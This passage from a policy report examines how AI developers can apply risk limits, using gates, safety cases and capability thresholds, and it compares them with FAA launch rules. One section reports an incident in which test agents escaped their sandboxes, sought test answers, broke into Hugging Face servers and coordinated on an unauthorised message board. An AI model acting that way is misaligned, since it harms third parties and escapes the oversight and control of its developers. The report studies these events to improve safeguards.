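The 0.6 points in the example is a central estimate, and the true value could be well above it. Suppose the company is 90% confident that the added risk is between 0.19 and 1.9 points, and describes its uncertainty with a lognormal distribution, which suits quantities that come from multiplying several uncertain factors. Under this distribution, the true value is as likely to be more than three times the central estimate as less than a third of it.

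The logarithm of the risk then has a standard deviation of ln(1.9 / 0.19) / (2 × 1.645), or about 0.70. The limit of 1 point is about 0.73 standard deviations above the median (ln(1 / 0.6) / 0.70), so the chance that the true value exceeds the limit is about 23%.

Whether the release passes depends on which statistic the company compares with the limit:

| Statistic | Added risk if 10% of attempts get help | Result | Largest share of attempts that would pass |
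|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.6 points | Pass | 17% |
| Mean | 0.77 points | Pass | 13% |
| 95th percentile | 1.9 points | Fail | 5% |

(The last column assumes that the uncertainty stays the same in relative terms as the safeguards improve.)

Depending on the statistic used, a limit of "no more than 1 percentage point" could permit a release in which 17% of attempts get help, or require safeguards more than three times as strong. The company has to choose the statistic when it sets the limit, because once it has an estimate, it will know which choice would permit the release.

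The median is the easiest figure to explain, since the true value is equally likely to be above or below it. But it doesn't reflect how far above it the true value might be. If the company knew much less and its 90% interval ran from 0.06 to 6 points, the median would still be 0.6 and the release would still pass. The mean would rise to 1.6 and the 95th percentile to 6, and the release would fail under either. A median rule therefore gives a company little reason to reduce its uncertainty.

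The mean has a better theoretical justification. When a company is unsure of the probability of an event, the mean of its distribution is the overall probability it should assign to that event. A company that wants to limit the expected number of disasters should therefore use the mean.

Using an upper percentile of the risk estimate adds protection against error and gives companies a reason to do research that narrows the range. But it depends on the extremes of the distribution, which experts find hardest to judge, and an overconfident expert will produce a 95th percentile that is too low. A company should also avoid adding the same protection twice. If it has already lowered its threshold to allow for bad estimates, applying the lower threshold to the 95th percentile may block releases that it would have considered safe enough.

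### Adding up risks and releases

Separate risks add up, so a company with a single limit for all of them has to compare their total with that limit. It first has to express the risks in a common unit, such as deaths or dollars of damage. It then has to add them, and the correct way to do so again depends on the statistic.

Suppose the limit of 1 point covers all billion-dollar disasters, and the company has three independent risks, each with a median of 0.32 points and the same relative uncertainty as before. The median of the total is about 1.1 points, which is over the limit, even though the three medians add up to only 0.96. This is because each distribution has a long upper tail, and at least one of the three risks is likely to be well above its median. The mean of the total equals the sum of the three means, which is 1.2 points here.

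Adding the 95th percentiles has the opposite problem. They sum to 3.0 points, while the 95th percentile of the total is about 2.3, because three independent risks are unlikely to be near their worst at the same time. If the risks share a cause, such as a bypass that defeats every safeguard, the true figure is closer to 3.0. The safest method is to simulate the total, including any shared causes, and compare the result with the limit.

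A company can also exceed the limit through successive releases that each pass on their own. If it releases a model that adds 0.6 points and then another that adds a further 0.6, together they exceed the limit. Unlike the four companies in the earlier example, which each measured their own contribution against a rising baseline, this company is responsible for the whole increase and can prevent it by applying the limit to everything it has on the market combined. The limit needs to cover small updates too, since ten updates that each add 0.1 points use it up.

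However, the company cannot always get the running total by adding up its past estimates. If it withdraws the old model, most of that model's risk goes away, unless the company had published the weights. If it keeps both models on sale and criminals switch to the better one, adding the two estimates counts the same attacks twice. The company therefore needs a new estimate of the risk that all its models together add.

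### Which decisions need a gate

A gate is a point that a company may not pass until it has compared the risk with its limit. Most discussion of risk thresholds has focused on the release to customers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the industry's earlier safety frameworks had focused mainly on deploying completed models, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead*. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 showed that serious harm can occur before a company reaches the release decision.

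OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software weaknesses. It ran them as agents, which use tools to work through a task in many steps, and kept them in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents found flaws in a service connected to the sandboxes, reached the internet and began looking for answers to the test. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data.

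For METR's investigation (2026), two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days. They found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

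A release gate could not have prevented this harm, because the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The company was running the tests partly to find out which safeguards its models would need before deployment, so the harm came from gathering evidence for release decisions.

An estimate of the risk of releasing the model to customers would also have been badly wrong for the tests, because OpenAI had not applied its usual product safeguards. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software surrounding ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during this kind of test. Residual risk depends on which safeguards are active, so each gate needs its own estimate.

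| Decision | Main ways harm could occur | Safeguards the estimate can count |
|---|---|---|
| Start or continue training | The model escapes its environment, or someone steals it | Isolation, monitoring, protection of the weights |
| Test for dangerous abilities | The model uses those abilities on real targets | Isolation, monitoring, a fast way to stop the test |
| Let staff use the model | The model misuses its access to company systems | Training for good behaviour, limited permissions, monitoring |
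| Release to customers | Customers misuse the model, or it causes harm while working for them | All of these where they apply, plus refusals and account checks |

The limit may also need different wording. In the worked example, it counts only criminal attacks after release, so an attack by the company's own agents during a test would not count, however much damage it caused. To cover all four decisions, the limit would have to apply to harm from developing, testing, using or releasing the model, and include attacks that no human ordered.

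Training needs a gate because agents can act on the world while they are still learning. OpenAI's agents left their first note for one another during a training run on 12 May and first reached the internet on 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Internal use also needs a gate because a model may behave differently over a long working session than in a test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use by OpenAI staff exposed failures that pre-deployment evaluations had missed. The company paused access, built new evaluations and then restored limited access.

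A company can apply a risk threshold before testing a model, even though it needs test results to estimate the risk. It can start with what it knows about earlier models, test an early version under tight isolation, and relax the restrictions only as results come in. OpenAI did something similar after the incident, when it held back its largest planned training run and used smaller ones to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards.

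Rules and practice have been moving in this direction. The risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covered externally deployed models but only some internal deployments. By November 2026, OpenAI required one safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before external release (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute observed in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks were emerging earlier, during development.

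Companies also need a rule for withdrawing an approval when new evidence arrives. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed the agents' messages and their forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July the company opened a security incident. It later rebuilt the affected service and resumed testing, but by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

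OpenAI has since told responders to pause any activity that triggers one of its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. When another model in training got limited internet access on 20 September, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

### Safety cases when no credible number exists

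For some risks, such as loss of control, a company may have no estimate it trusts. It can still compare the risk with its threshold by writing a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. To write one, the company breaks an overall claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence.

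This counts as direct use if the overall claim is that the risk is below the stated limit. The company can support that claim with good reasons to think the risk cannot exceed the limit, even without a best estimate. Suppose a weaker model than the one in the worked example could raise an attack's chance of success from 0.1% to at most 0.14%. Even if the model helped with all 20 attempts, the added risk would be at most 20 × 0.04%, or 0.8 percentage points. The company could show that the model passes without forecasting how many criminals would use it.

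For loss of control, the smaller claims might be that agents cannot leave their sandbox, that monitors would alert staff quickly if they did, and that staff could then stop them. A company can test each claim even if it cannot turn them into a probability. But the argument still depends on its assumptions being true. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before July 2026, but the agents escaped by combining previously unknown vulnerabilities, so a safety case that relied on the sandbox alone would have been wrong.

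A written case would still have had one advantage. If OpenAI had stated that its permission to continue depended on agents having no internet access, the staff who saw agents online in May would have known the permission no longer held.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce a safety case (structured safety documentation) before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, described how the reviews would work. A second staff member looks for holes in the case, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any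 one of them can veto the run. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must start a plan to pause all affected training.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted that these guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

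The dissenting report and the vetoes make it harder for a weak argument to get through, but the reviewers still need to know how much risk is too much. If the overall claim is only that the safeguards are "adequate", each reviewer has to set their own limit, so two reviewers could agree on all the evidence and still vote differently.

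## Using the risk threshold indirectly to set capability thresholds

A company that uses its risk threshold indirectly completes most of the process before it has a model to release. It first writes a rule about model capabilities. Once a model is ready, staff test it and follow the rule.

### The procedure

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Take the risk limit, including its period, baseline and rule for handling uncertainty.
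2. Run the risk model backwards. Instead of entering a model's abilities and calculating the risk, enter the limit and solve for the ability at which the risk would reach it.
3. Describe that ability precisely enough for staff to recognise it.
4. Choose evaluations that would detect it.
5. Place an alarm level below it, so that the company has time to prepare.
6. Attach safeguards that the company estimates would bring the risk of such a model back under the limit.
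7. Set a date for revising the threshold, and list the events that would trigger an earlier revision.

Capability thresholds derived from a risk model protect only against the scenarios in that model, and no model covers every scenario. For example, a company that has modelled only ransomware and phishing does not yet know which capabilities would make attacks on power grids too likely.

A company's risk model need not be the only basis for its capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep a capability threshold that its risk model suggests is too loose if the capability has large benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the model's estimate.

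### Running the worked example backwards

In the worked example, criminals attempt 20 billion-dollar cyberattacks a year, a model helps with half of them, and an attempt without help succeeds 0.1% of the time. The company accepts at most 1 percentage point of added risk. It does not yet know how much its next model will help attackers, so the success rate with help is the unknown:

20 × 0.5 × (assisted success rate − 0.1%) = 1 percentage point

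The assisted success rate is 0.2%, so a model reaches the limit when it doubles attackers' chance of success. The model in the earlier example quadrupled that chance, so it would be well over this threshold.

However, the result depends heavily on how many attacks criminals attempt, which no evaluation of the model can measure:

| Attempts per year | Assisted success rate at which added risk reaches 1 point | Multiple of the unassisted rate |
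|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 5 |
| 20 | 0.2% | 2 |
| 40 | 0.15% | 1.5 |

The critical multiple also depends on the other assumptions. If the model helped with all 20 attempts instead of half, the multiple would again be 1.5. If unassisted attempts succeeded only 0.05% of the time, it would be 3.

The company therefore still relies on an uncertain risk estimate, but it makes that estimate when it sets the capability threshold instead of when it decides whether to release a model. An employee who later reports that a model is below the threshold is relying on a forecast of how many criminals will attack, even if she has never seen that forecast.

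Estimating risk when setting capability thresholds, rather than when deciding whether to release a model, has some advantages. No finished model is waiting for approval, and the company has time to consult outside experts. Koessler and colleagues point out that the link between a risk estimate and a particular release is also less obvious, so staff have less incentive, though still some, to produce a conveniently low figure. However, the experts have to judge a model that does not exist yet.

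The company still has to decide how cautious to be. If it sets the threshold at a doubling, its central estimate of the added risk at that point equals the limit, so there is an even chance that the true risk is above it. Suppose the estimate is as uncertain as in the direct-use example, with a 90% interval from about a third of the central figure to about three times it. The company would then have to set the threshold at a multiple of about 1.8 to keep the mean within the limit, or about 1.3 to keep the 95th percentile within it.

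### Describing the ability and testing for it

A company cannot observe before release whether a model "doubles attackers' chance of success", so its staff need a capability they can test. The SaferAI cyber risk models provide one way to find it. For these, experts estimated how likely an attacker was to succeed with help from an AI model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty. A company can start with a doubled chance of success and use such estimates to find the corresponding task difficulty.

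Suppose experts gave the following estimates for the worked example (the figures are invented), measuring difficulty by how long a professional would need for the task:

| Hardest hacking task the model can complete | Assisted success rate | Added risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.11% | 0.1 points |
| 5 hours | 0.15% | 0.5 points |
| 10 hours | 0.2% | 1 point |
| 40 hours | 0.4% | 3 points |

The capability threshold would then be the ability to complete hacking tasks that take a professional 10 hours. The company would have to specify details such as which tools the model may use, how many tries it gets and how often it has to succeed. The threshold would fall to 5-hour tasks if criminals made 40 attempts a year, and rise to somewhere above 40 hours if they made five.

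The evaluations need to include tasks both below and above the capability threshold. If the hardest task takes 8 hours and the model solves every task, staff learn only that the model might be over the threshold. The tasks also need to cover every skill the attack requires, which may include social engineering.

### Placing an alarm level

An alarm level is set below the capability threshold. When a model reaches it, the company starts to prepare, for example by testing more often and building the safeguards it will need at the threshold. Without an alarm level, the company might discover that its newest model has crossed the threshold before any suitable safeguards are ready.

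The alarm should be further below the threshold the faster models improve and the longer the company needs to respond. Suppose the length of the tasks a company's models can complete doubles every six months. The company tests its models every three months and needs another three months to build safeguards. If a model passes the alarm level the day after a test, the safeguards will be ready about six months later, when the company's models can do tasks twice as long. To have safeguards ready by the time its models reach a threshold of 10 hours, the company has to set the alarm at 5 hours. If the length doubles every three months instead, it has to set the alarm at 2.5 hours.

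This margin allows for progress between tests but not for errors in the risk model. If criminals really make 40 attempts a year, a model that can complete 5-hour tasks already reaches the limit of 1 point, so the alarm would give no advance warning. Unreliable measurements of the ability need a further margin.

Experts have badly misjudged how soon models would reach a capability level that sounds dangerous. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, most participants thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, months after the survey. A company that had timed its safeguards to that forecast would have introduced them at least five years late.

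### Attaching safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes the pairing of capability thresholds with safeguards as an "if-then" structure. This structure spares developers from building expensive safeguards for abilities that no model has yet.

The risk model can also show how strong the safeguards have to be. In the worked example, if an AI model doubles the success rate, it can help with up to half of the attempts before the added risk reaches 1 point. That share falls to 17% if the AI model quadruples the success rate, and to 10% if it multiplies the rate by six.

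The identity checks, automatic blocking and account bans in the direct-use example reduced the share to 10%. The company could therefore require those safeguards for any model above the 10-hour threshold. It would need another capability threshold where the assisted success rate reaches 0.6%, because those safeguards would not be enough above that rate.

When a model crosses the threshold, staff have to check that the safeguards keep the share at 10%. If they only confirm that identity checks and blocking are in place, they could approve a release in which criminals easily get around both. Koessler and colleagues suggest that companies also consider general principles of safe design, such as redundancy. A company might require two independent safeguards even if it estimated that one would be enough, because the estimate could be wrong.

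### Expert estimates of biological risk

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports experts' estimates of risk conditional on what AI can do. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. It asked them how likely humans were to cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how their answers would change if large language models (LLMs) reached various levels of ability. One level was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix problems in virology experiments.

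| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline, with no particular ability assumed | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

A developer could use these figures to set a capability threshold. If the developer would accept at most 1 percentage point of added annual risk, a model that matched the virologists would exceed that limit, because it would add 1.2 points. The safeguards in the last row would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds in the influenza scenario.

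A developer could not take credit for all of that reduction, though. The scenario assumed that companies protected their models against users who try to get around safeguards, and that governments required suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. An AI company controls only the first of these, and only for its own models. If it counts on screening, it has to check that the law exists and that suppliers follow it.

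The estimates are also hard to reconcile. Half of non-experts being able to make influenza virus sounds much more dangerous than AI doing well on a virology test, yet the median expert gave the first scenario a slightly lower risk. The difference may be noise, but it suggests that experts do not know precisely how each ability relates to harm.

Another problem with using conditional forecasts to set thresholds is that experts who imagined AI matching the virologists probably also imagined it being better at many other things, and some of the added risk may have come from those other abilities. A model trained specifically on virology troubleshooting could therefore cross the threshold without creating the danger the experts had in mind, and a model below the threshold might still give excellent help with the rest of an attack.

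Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built an explicit risk model for a narrower scenario, in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. His model uses six quantities:

- how many people have the relevant background
- what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory
- what share of attackers the authorities would stop
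- how many would try in a given year
- how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic
- how many people the epidemic would kill

Righetti defined his capability thresholds by the results of future experiments. One is that a randomised trial finds AI enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise influenza. Another is that an expert panel judges AI-assisted attack plans to be satisfactory. He estimated that if AI crossed both thresholds and nobody added safeguards, the annual probability of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed his work, and their median estimates were 0.1% before AI crossed both thresholds and 0.6% after.

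The ranges around these figures are very wide. Righetti's 90% interval for the risk after AI crosses the thresholds runs from 0.15%, the same as his central estimate without AI, to 13%, or about one epidemic every eight years. Two companies with the same risk limit could therefore use his model to justify very different capability thresholds. His estimate and the institute's are also not fully independent, because he used data from a forecasting survey that the institute helped to run.

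### Test scores and harm

By early 2025, AI models were doing very well on written biology tests. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models and found that o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists on text-only questions from the Virology Capabilities Test. But many steps separate a high score from actual harm. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that information cannot do harm until somebody makes and releases a biological agent. It found little theory or evidence on how much the risk across these later steps rises when information is easier to access.

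Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested a later step in the chain. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory, with no human guidance on the tasks.

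The main outcome was how many participants completed three tasks that together model the essential steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 77 people with LLMs, 4 succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM.

The results were a little more favourable to AI on smaller steps. In the task of keeping human cells alive, 69% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The LLM group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

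*LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* (2026) found that, on tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with LLMs were about four times as accurate as those without, and beat experts on three of the four benchmarks where a comparison was possible. A company that set its capability threshold by such results would have concluded that the models greatly increased the danger, while one that relied on the laboratory trial would have seen little or no effect.

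Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know which question to ask next, while experts write benchmark questions using the right technical terms. The models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. Skills such as keeping samples free of contamination may also be easier to learn from a video than from text.

### What the trial can and cannot rule out

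The difference in the main result amounts to about one person, so the uncertainty is large. The ratio between the groups' success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with LLMs doing anything from cutting novices' success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Suppose a developer had set its biological threshold at a doubling of novices' success, as in the cyber example. The trial would not show whether the models had crossed it, so the developer's rule must cover inconclusive results. If the developer must show that a model is below the threshold, these models fail, because the interval extends past 2. If critics must show that a model is above it, these models pass.

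The trial was too small because far fewer people succeeded than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without LLMs and 40% with them. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard formula, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%. To detect a 1.3-fold increase, the most cautious threshold in the cyber example, it would need about 2,800 in each.

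The trial also differed from a real attack in ways that could have skewed the result in either direction. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into a complete project. But they could work only during the sessions, and a determined attacker might spend much longer. Many made limited use of the models, and 40% of the LLM group never uploaded an image for analysis. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, an account by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, calls the results a snapshot of mid-2025 against which to compare later ones. Developers have since replaced the models used in the trial.

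### How forecasters responded

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a new panel of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists before and after the trial. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that the median forecaster had expected 27% of the LLM group to complete the three tasks. Virologists were the furthest off, with a median of 40%, while superforecasters expected 16%. A company that asks only subject experts how much its model would help a novice may therefore get an estimate that is far too high.

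After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. This survey counted outbreaks that caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Even the initial 0.3% estimate casts some doubt on the earlier study, because AI had already matched the virologists on the test by the time of the new survey, and the earlier experts had associated that ability with a risk of 1.5%. The panels were different, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that people do not treat the test score as a sign of danger once a model has achieved it.

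Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to estimate outbreak risk if a repeat of the trial with newer models had different results. The median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the LLM group completed the tasks, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did.

As in the cyber example, a developer can work backwards from these figures to a capability threshold. Suppose the developer accepts 0.2 percentage points of added risk, which would bring the total to 0.5%. Linear interpolation between the first two estimates gives that level of risk when about 15% of novices with AI complete the tasks, so that would be the capability threshold. A trial of the same size would have a reasonable chance of detecting such a large effect.

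A strict limit is harder to convert into a capability threshold. The example at the start of this report allowed an added risk of 1 in 100,000 a year. Assuming the same linear relationship, a model would reach that limit if it enabled one more novice in every 2,000 to complete the tasks, an effect too small for any practical trial to detect. A developer with such a limit would need either a threshold based on a much easier test, with a large margin, or some other argument that the model was safe.

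The median also doesn't show how much the forecasters disagreed. In the initial survey, a quarter of them put the outbreak risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times higher. Their estimates moved closer together after they saw the trial results and one another's forecasts.

### Why the possibility of harm is not enough

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues observed that developers setting capability thresholds seemed to consider mostly whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. They argued that this can make thresholds too strict, because other factors may prevent the harm.

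In the worked example, a model that raises attackers' success rate from 0.1% to 0.11% could contribute to a billion-dollar attack, but it would add only 0.1 percentage points of risk, a tenth of what the company accepts. If the company withheld the model because harm was possible, it would deny customers a useful product to prevent a risk it had already accepted.

The effect is even larger for attacks that hardly anyone attempts. If criminals made only one attempt every ten years, a model could raise the success rate from 0.1% to about 20% before the added risk reached 1 point. A threshold based only on possibility would treat this case the same as one with 20 attempts a year.

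Ignoring likelihood can also make a threshold too loose. A company that focuses on the most alarming abilities may set its threshold at expert-level hacking and overlook a model that gives modest help to very many criminals. With 40 attempts a year, a 50% increase in the success rate is enough to reach the limit. Koessler and colleagues add that companies may accept very different levels of risk in different areas without noticing, and so spend their safety budget where it does less good.

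Companies still have reasons to consider whether a harm is possible, not just how likely it is. The Frontier Model Forum argues that some harms are so severe that developers should plan for them even if they are unlikely. A company with no usable estimate of likelihood also needs a starting point, and a threshold that is too strict is easier to correct than a catastrophe. But a company that wants extra caution for these reasons can add it to the limit or the safety margin, where others can see how much it has added.

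### When a capability threshold goes out of date

A capability threshold relies on assumptions about the world at the time the company wrote it. Suppose the company in the worked example sets its threshold at a doubling of the success rate, and the number of attempts then rises from 20 to 40 a year. A model exactly at the threshold now adds 2 points of risk, twice the limit, but staff who follow the rule will still treat anything below the threshold as safe. If attempts instead fall to five a year, the same model adds only 0.25 points, and the company will impose safeguards that its limit does not require.

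The evaluation results would not show either change, so the company should record its assumptions alongside the threshold and monitor them. It could revise the threshold every year, and sooner if the number of attempts falls outside 15 to 25, the range in which the critical multiple stays between about 1.8 and 2.3. Other reasons to revise it early might include a new method of attack, a widely shared way around the safeguards, or a tool that lets people get much more out of the same model.

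A company can also use revision to loosen a threshold just as its newest model approaches it. Deriving the threshold from a risk limit offers some protection, because outsiders can ask which assumption has changed and what evidence supports the change. A company with no underlying limit can simply say that its understanding has improved. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may also update thresholds because society has become more or less tolerant of risk. That would change the limit itself, and a company should say so instead of presenting the change as a new estimate.

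New models can arrive faster than developers can gather the evidence needed for a revision. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models during the eight-week laboratory trial, and Hong and colleagues published their results about six months after the trial ended. A developer cannot wait that long before each release, so it would have to use quicker tests for individual models and run occasional laboratory trials to check how much real-world help a given test score represents.

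## How rocket launches, nuclear plants and aircraft software apply risk limits

Koessler and colleagues write that other industries most commonly apply risk thresholds directly, and they name American nuclear regulation as an exception that applies them indirectly. The regulations are more mixed than this suggests. A rocket company in the United States has to estimate the risk of every launch, but it also follows limits it worked out beforehand from the risk threshold. Aircraft makers calculate failure rates for their hardware but not for their software.

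### Rocket launches

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches in the United States. Its current rule, *Safety criteria* (eCFR), has covered all launch licensing since March 2026 (FAA, 2026). An operator may launch only if the expected number of casualties among the public is at most 1 × 10<sup>-4</sup>, or an average of one person killed or seriously injured per 10,000 launches. The risk to any one member of the public may not exceed one in a million per launch. This is direct use because the thresholds determine whether the operator may launch.

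To estimate the casualties, the operator simulates the flight. It models how far the rocket could stray after each kind of malfunction, how it would break up, and where the wind would carry the pieces. It then compares the debris with a map of where people are at that time, including whether they are indoors, and estimates how many would be hurt. The total is:

expected casualties = sum over all malfunctions of (probability of the malfunction × average casualties if it happens)

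The operator can do this before launch day, if it accounts for every condition in which it might launch, or during the countdown, using the latest data.

Most of these steps rely on physics or population records. The probability of failure is harder to estimate. Until a rocket has flown twice, the operator uses the record of similar rockets. After that, it has to base the estimate on the rocket's own record.

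Estimates of a rocket's failure probability can differ widely even when it has a long launch record. The Delta II rocket had failed 9 times in 227 launches before it carried NASA's GRAIL mission. According to FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016), valid methods still gave average failure probabilities from under 2% to over 4%. Suppose a failure would cause 0.004 casualties on average (an invented figure). The expected number of casualties would be 8 × 10<sup>-5</sup> at a 2% failure probability, which is within the risk limit, but 1.6 × 10<sup>-4</sup> at 4%, which exceeds it.

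The failure probability of a new rocket is much more uncertain. After two flights, both successful, one standard method gives an estimate of 28%, with about a 20% chance that the true value is at least twice as high.

### Why the FAA changed its limit

In 2016, the FAA replaced its three separate limits of 30 × 10<sup>-6</sup> for debris, toxic release and blast with a combined limit of 1 × 10<sup>-4</sup>. A launch with debris risk slightly above the old limit but no toxic risk could now pass.

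The FAA was following the US Air Force, which had conducted more than 5,000 launches under the older limit. In 2010 the Air Force concluded that it could adopt the looser combined limit without harming public safety, and NASA revised its policy the same year. The FAA also expected fewer waiver requests, which would save the agency and the industry between $8.3 million and $16.7 million.

The new limit has only one significant digit, so an estimate of 149 × 10<sup>-6</sup> rounds down and passes. ACTA, a company that had developed software for measuring the uncertainty in such estimates, objected that this was 50% looser than Air Force and NASA practice. The FAA replied that the estimates were too uncertain for the difference between 100 and 149 to be meaningful. That is a good reason to ignore the second digit, but it does not explain why the uncertainty should be resolved in the operator's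 favor. ACTA had suggested a limit of 9 × 10<sup>-5</sup>, which would have ruled out estimates above 100 × 10<sup>-6</sup> even with rounding. The FAA rejected this too, saying it implied more precision than the estimates could support.

The FAA can still waive the limit, as it did for certain flights of SpaceX's Starship in *Waiver of Launch Collective Risk Limit for a Near-Orbital Trajectory*. The agency had argued in 2016 that a regulator should set its normal limit below the level it might accept in unusual circumstances. The rocket company Blue Origin wanted a limit of 1 × 10<sup>-3</sup>, because government launch sites had sometimes allowed that much risk for non-commercial reentries. It also argued that companies could not know the real limit if the regulator kept waiving the official one.

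The limit applies to each launch, so it does not cap the industry's total risk, which can grow with the number of launches. If companies made 200 launches a year, each exactly at the limit, the expected number of casualties would be 0.02 a year. The Aerospace Rulemaking Committee's *Recommendation Report* (2026) describes an alternative proposed by the FAA, on which the committee of industry and government representatives could not agree. The whole industry would get an annual risk budget based on its value to the country, and each mission's limit would depend on how much the rocket could carry. A similar budget for AI would prevent the gradual increase in total risk that can occur when developers each apply their own limit, but someone would have to divide it among competing companies.

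### Launch rules that use the limit indirectly

When a rocket veers off course, staff have no time to estimate casualties and debate the result, so the operator must set flight safety limits in advance, partly to keep expected casualties within the threshold. If valid data show that the rocket has crossed one of these limits, its flight safety system must end the flight, for example by cutting the engines or destroying the rocket. This is indirect use with a determining rule, and it operates alongside the direct calculation that allowed the launch.

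The standard the flight safety system must meet depends on a different measure, called conditional expected casualties. This is the average number of casualties if a particular failure happens, however unlikely that failure is.

| Conditional expected casualties from the worst foreseeable failure | Flight safety system required |
|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100 | One that meets the strictest reliability standard |
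| Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 | One that meets a less demanding standard |
| 1 in 1,000 or less | None, for the purpose of preventing high-consequence events |

(An operator can also try to persuade the FAA that its vehicle is reliable enough without such a system.)

In the example above, a failure would cause 0.004 casualties on average, which falls in the middle row. Making the rocket ten times more reliable would cut the expected casualties to a tenth but leave the rocket in the same row.

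Like a capability threshold based on whether a model could cause serious harm, this measure ignores how likely the harm is, and it has run into the same difficulty. The Aerospace Rulemaking Committee reported that the test was virtually impossible for vehicles returning from orbit to pass, because their debris could land across a very large area and ending the flight early would not help. The FAA no longer allows some reentries that it used to license, and companies routinely ask for waivers. The committee wanted to let operators show that a high-consequence event was "extremely remote", which would bring likelihood back into the test. Rocket companies have an interest in looser rules, but if a rule needs routine waivers, the regulator is already deciding on some other basis.

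### Nuclear plants

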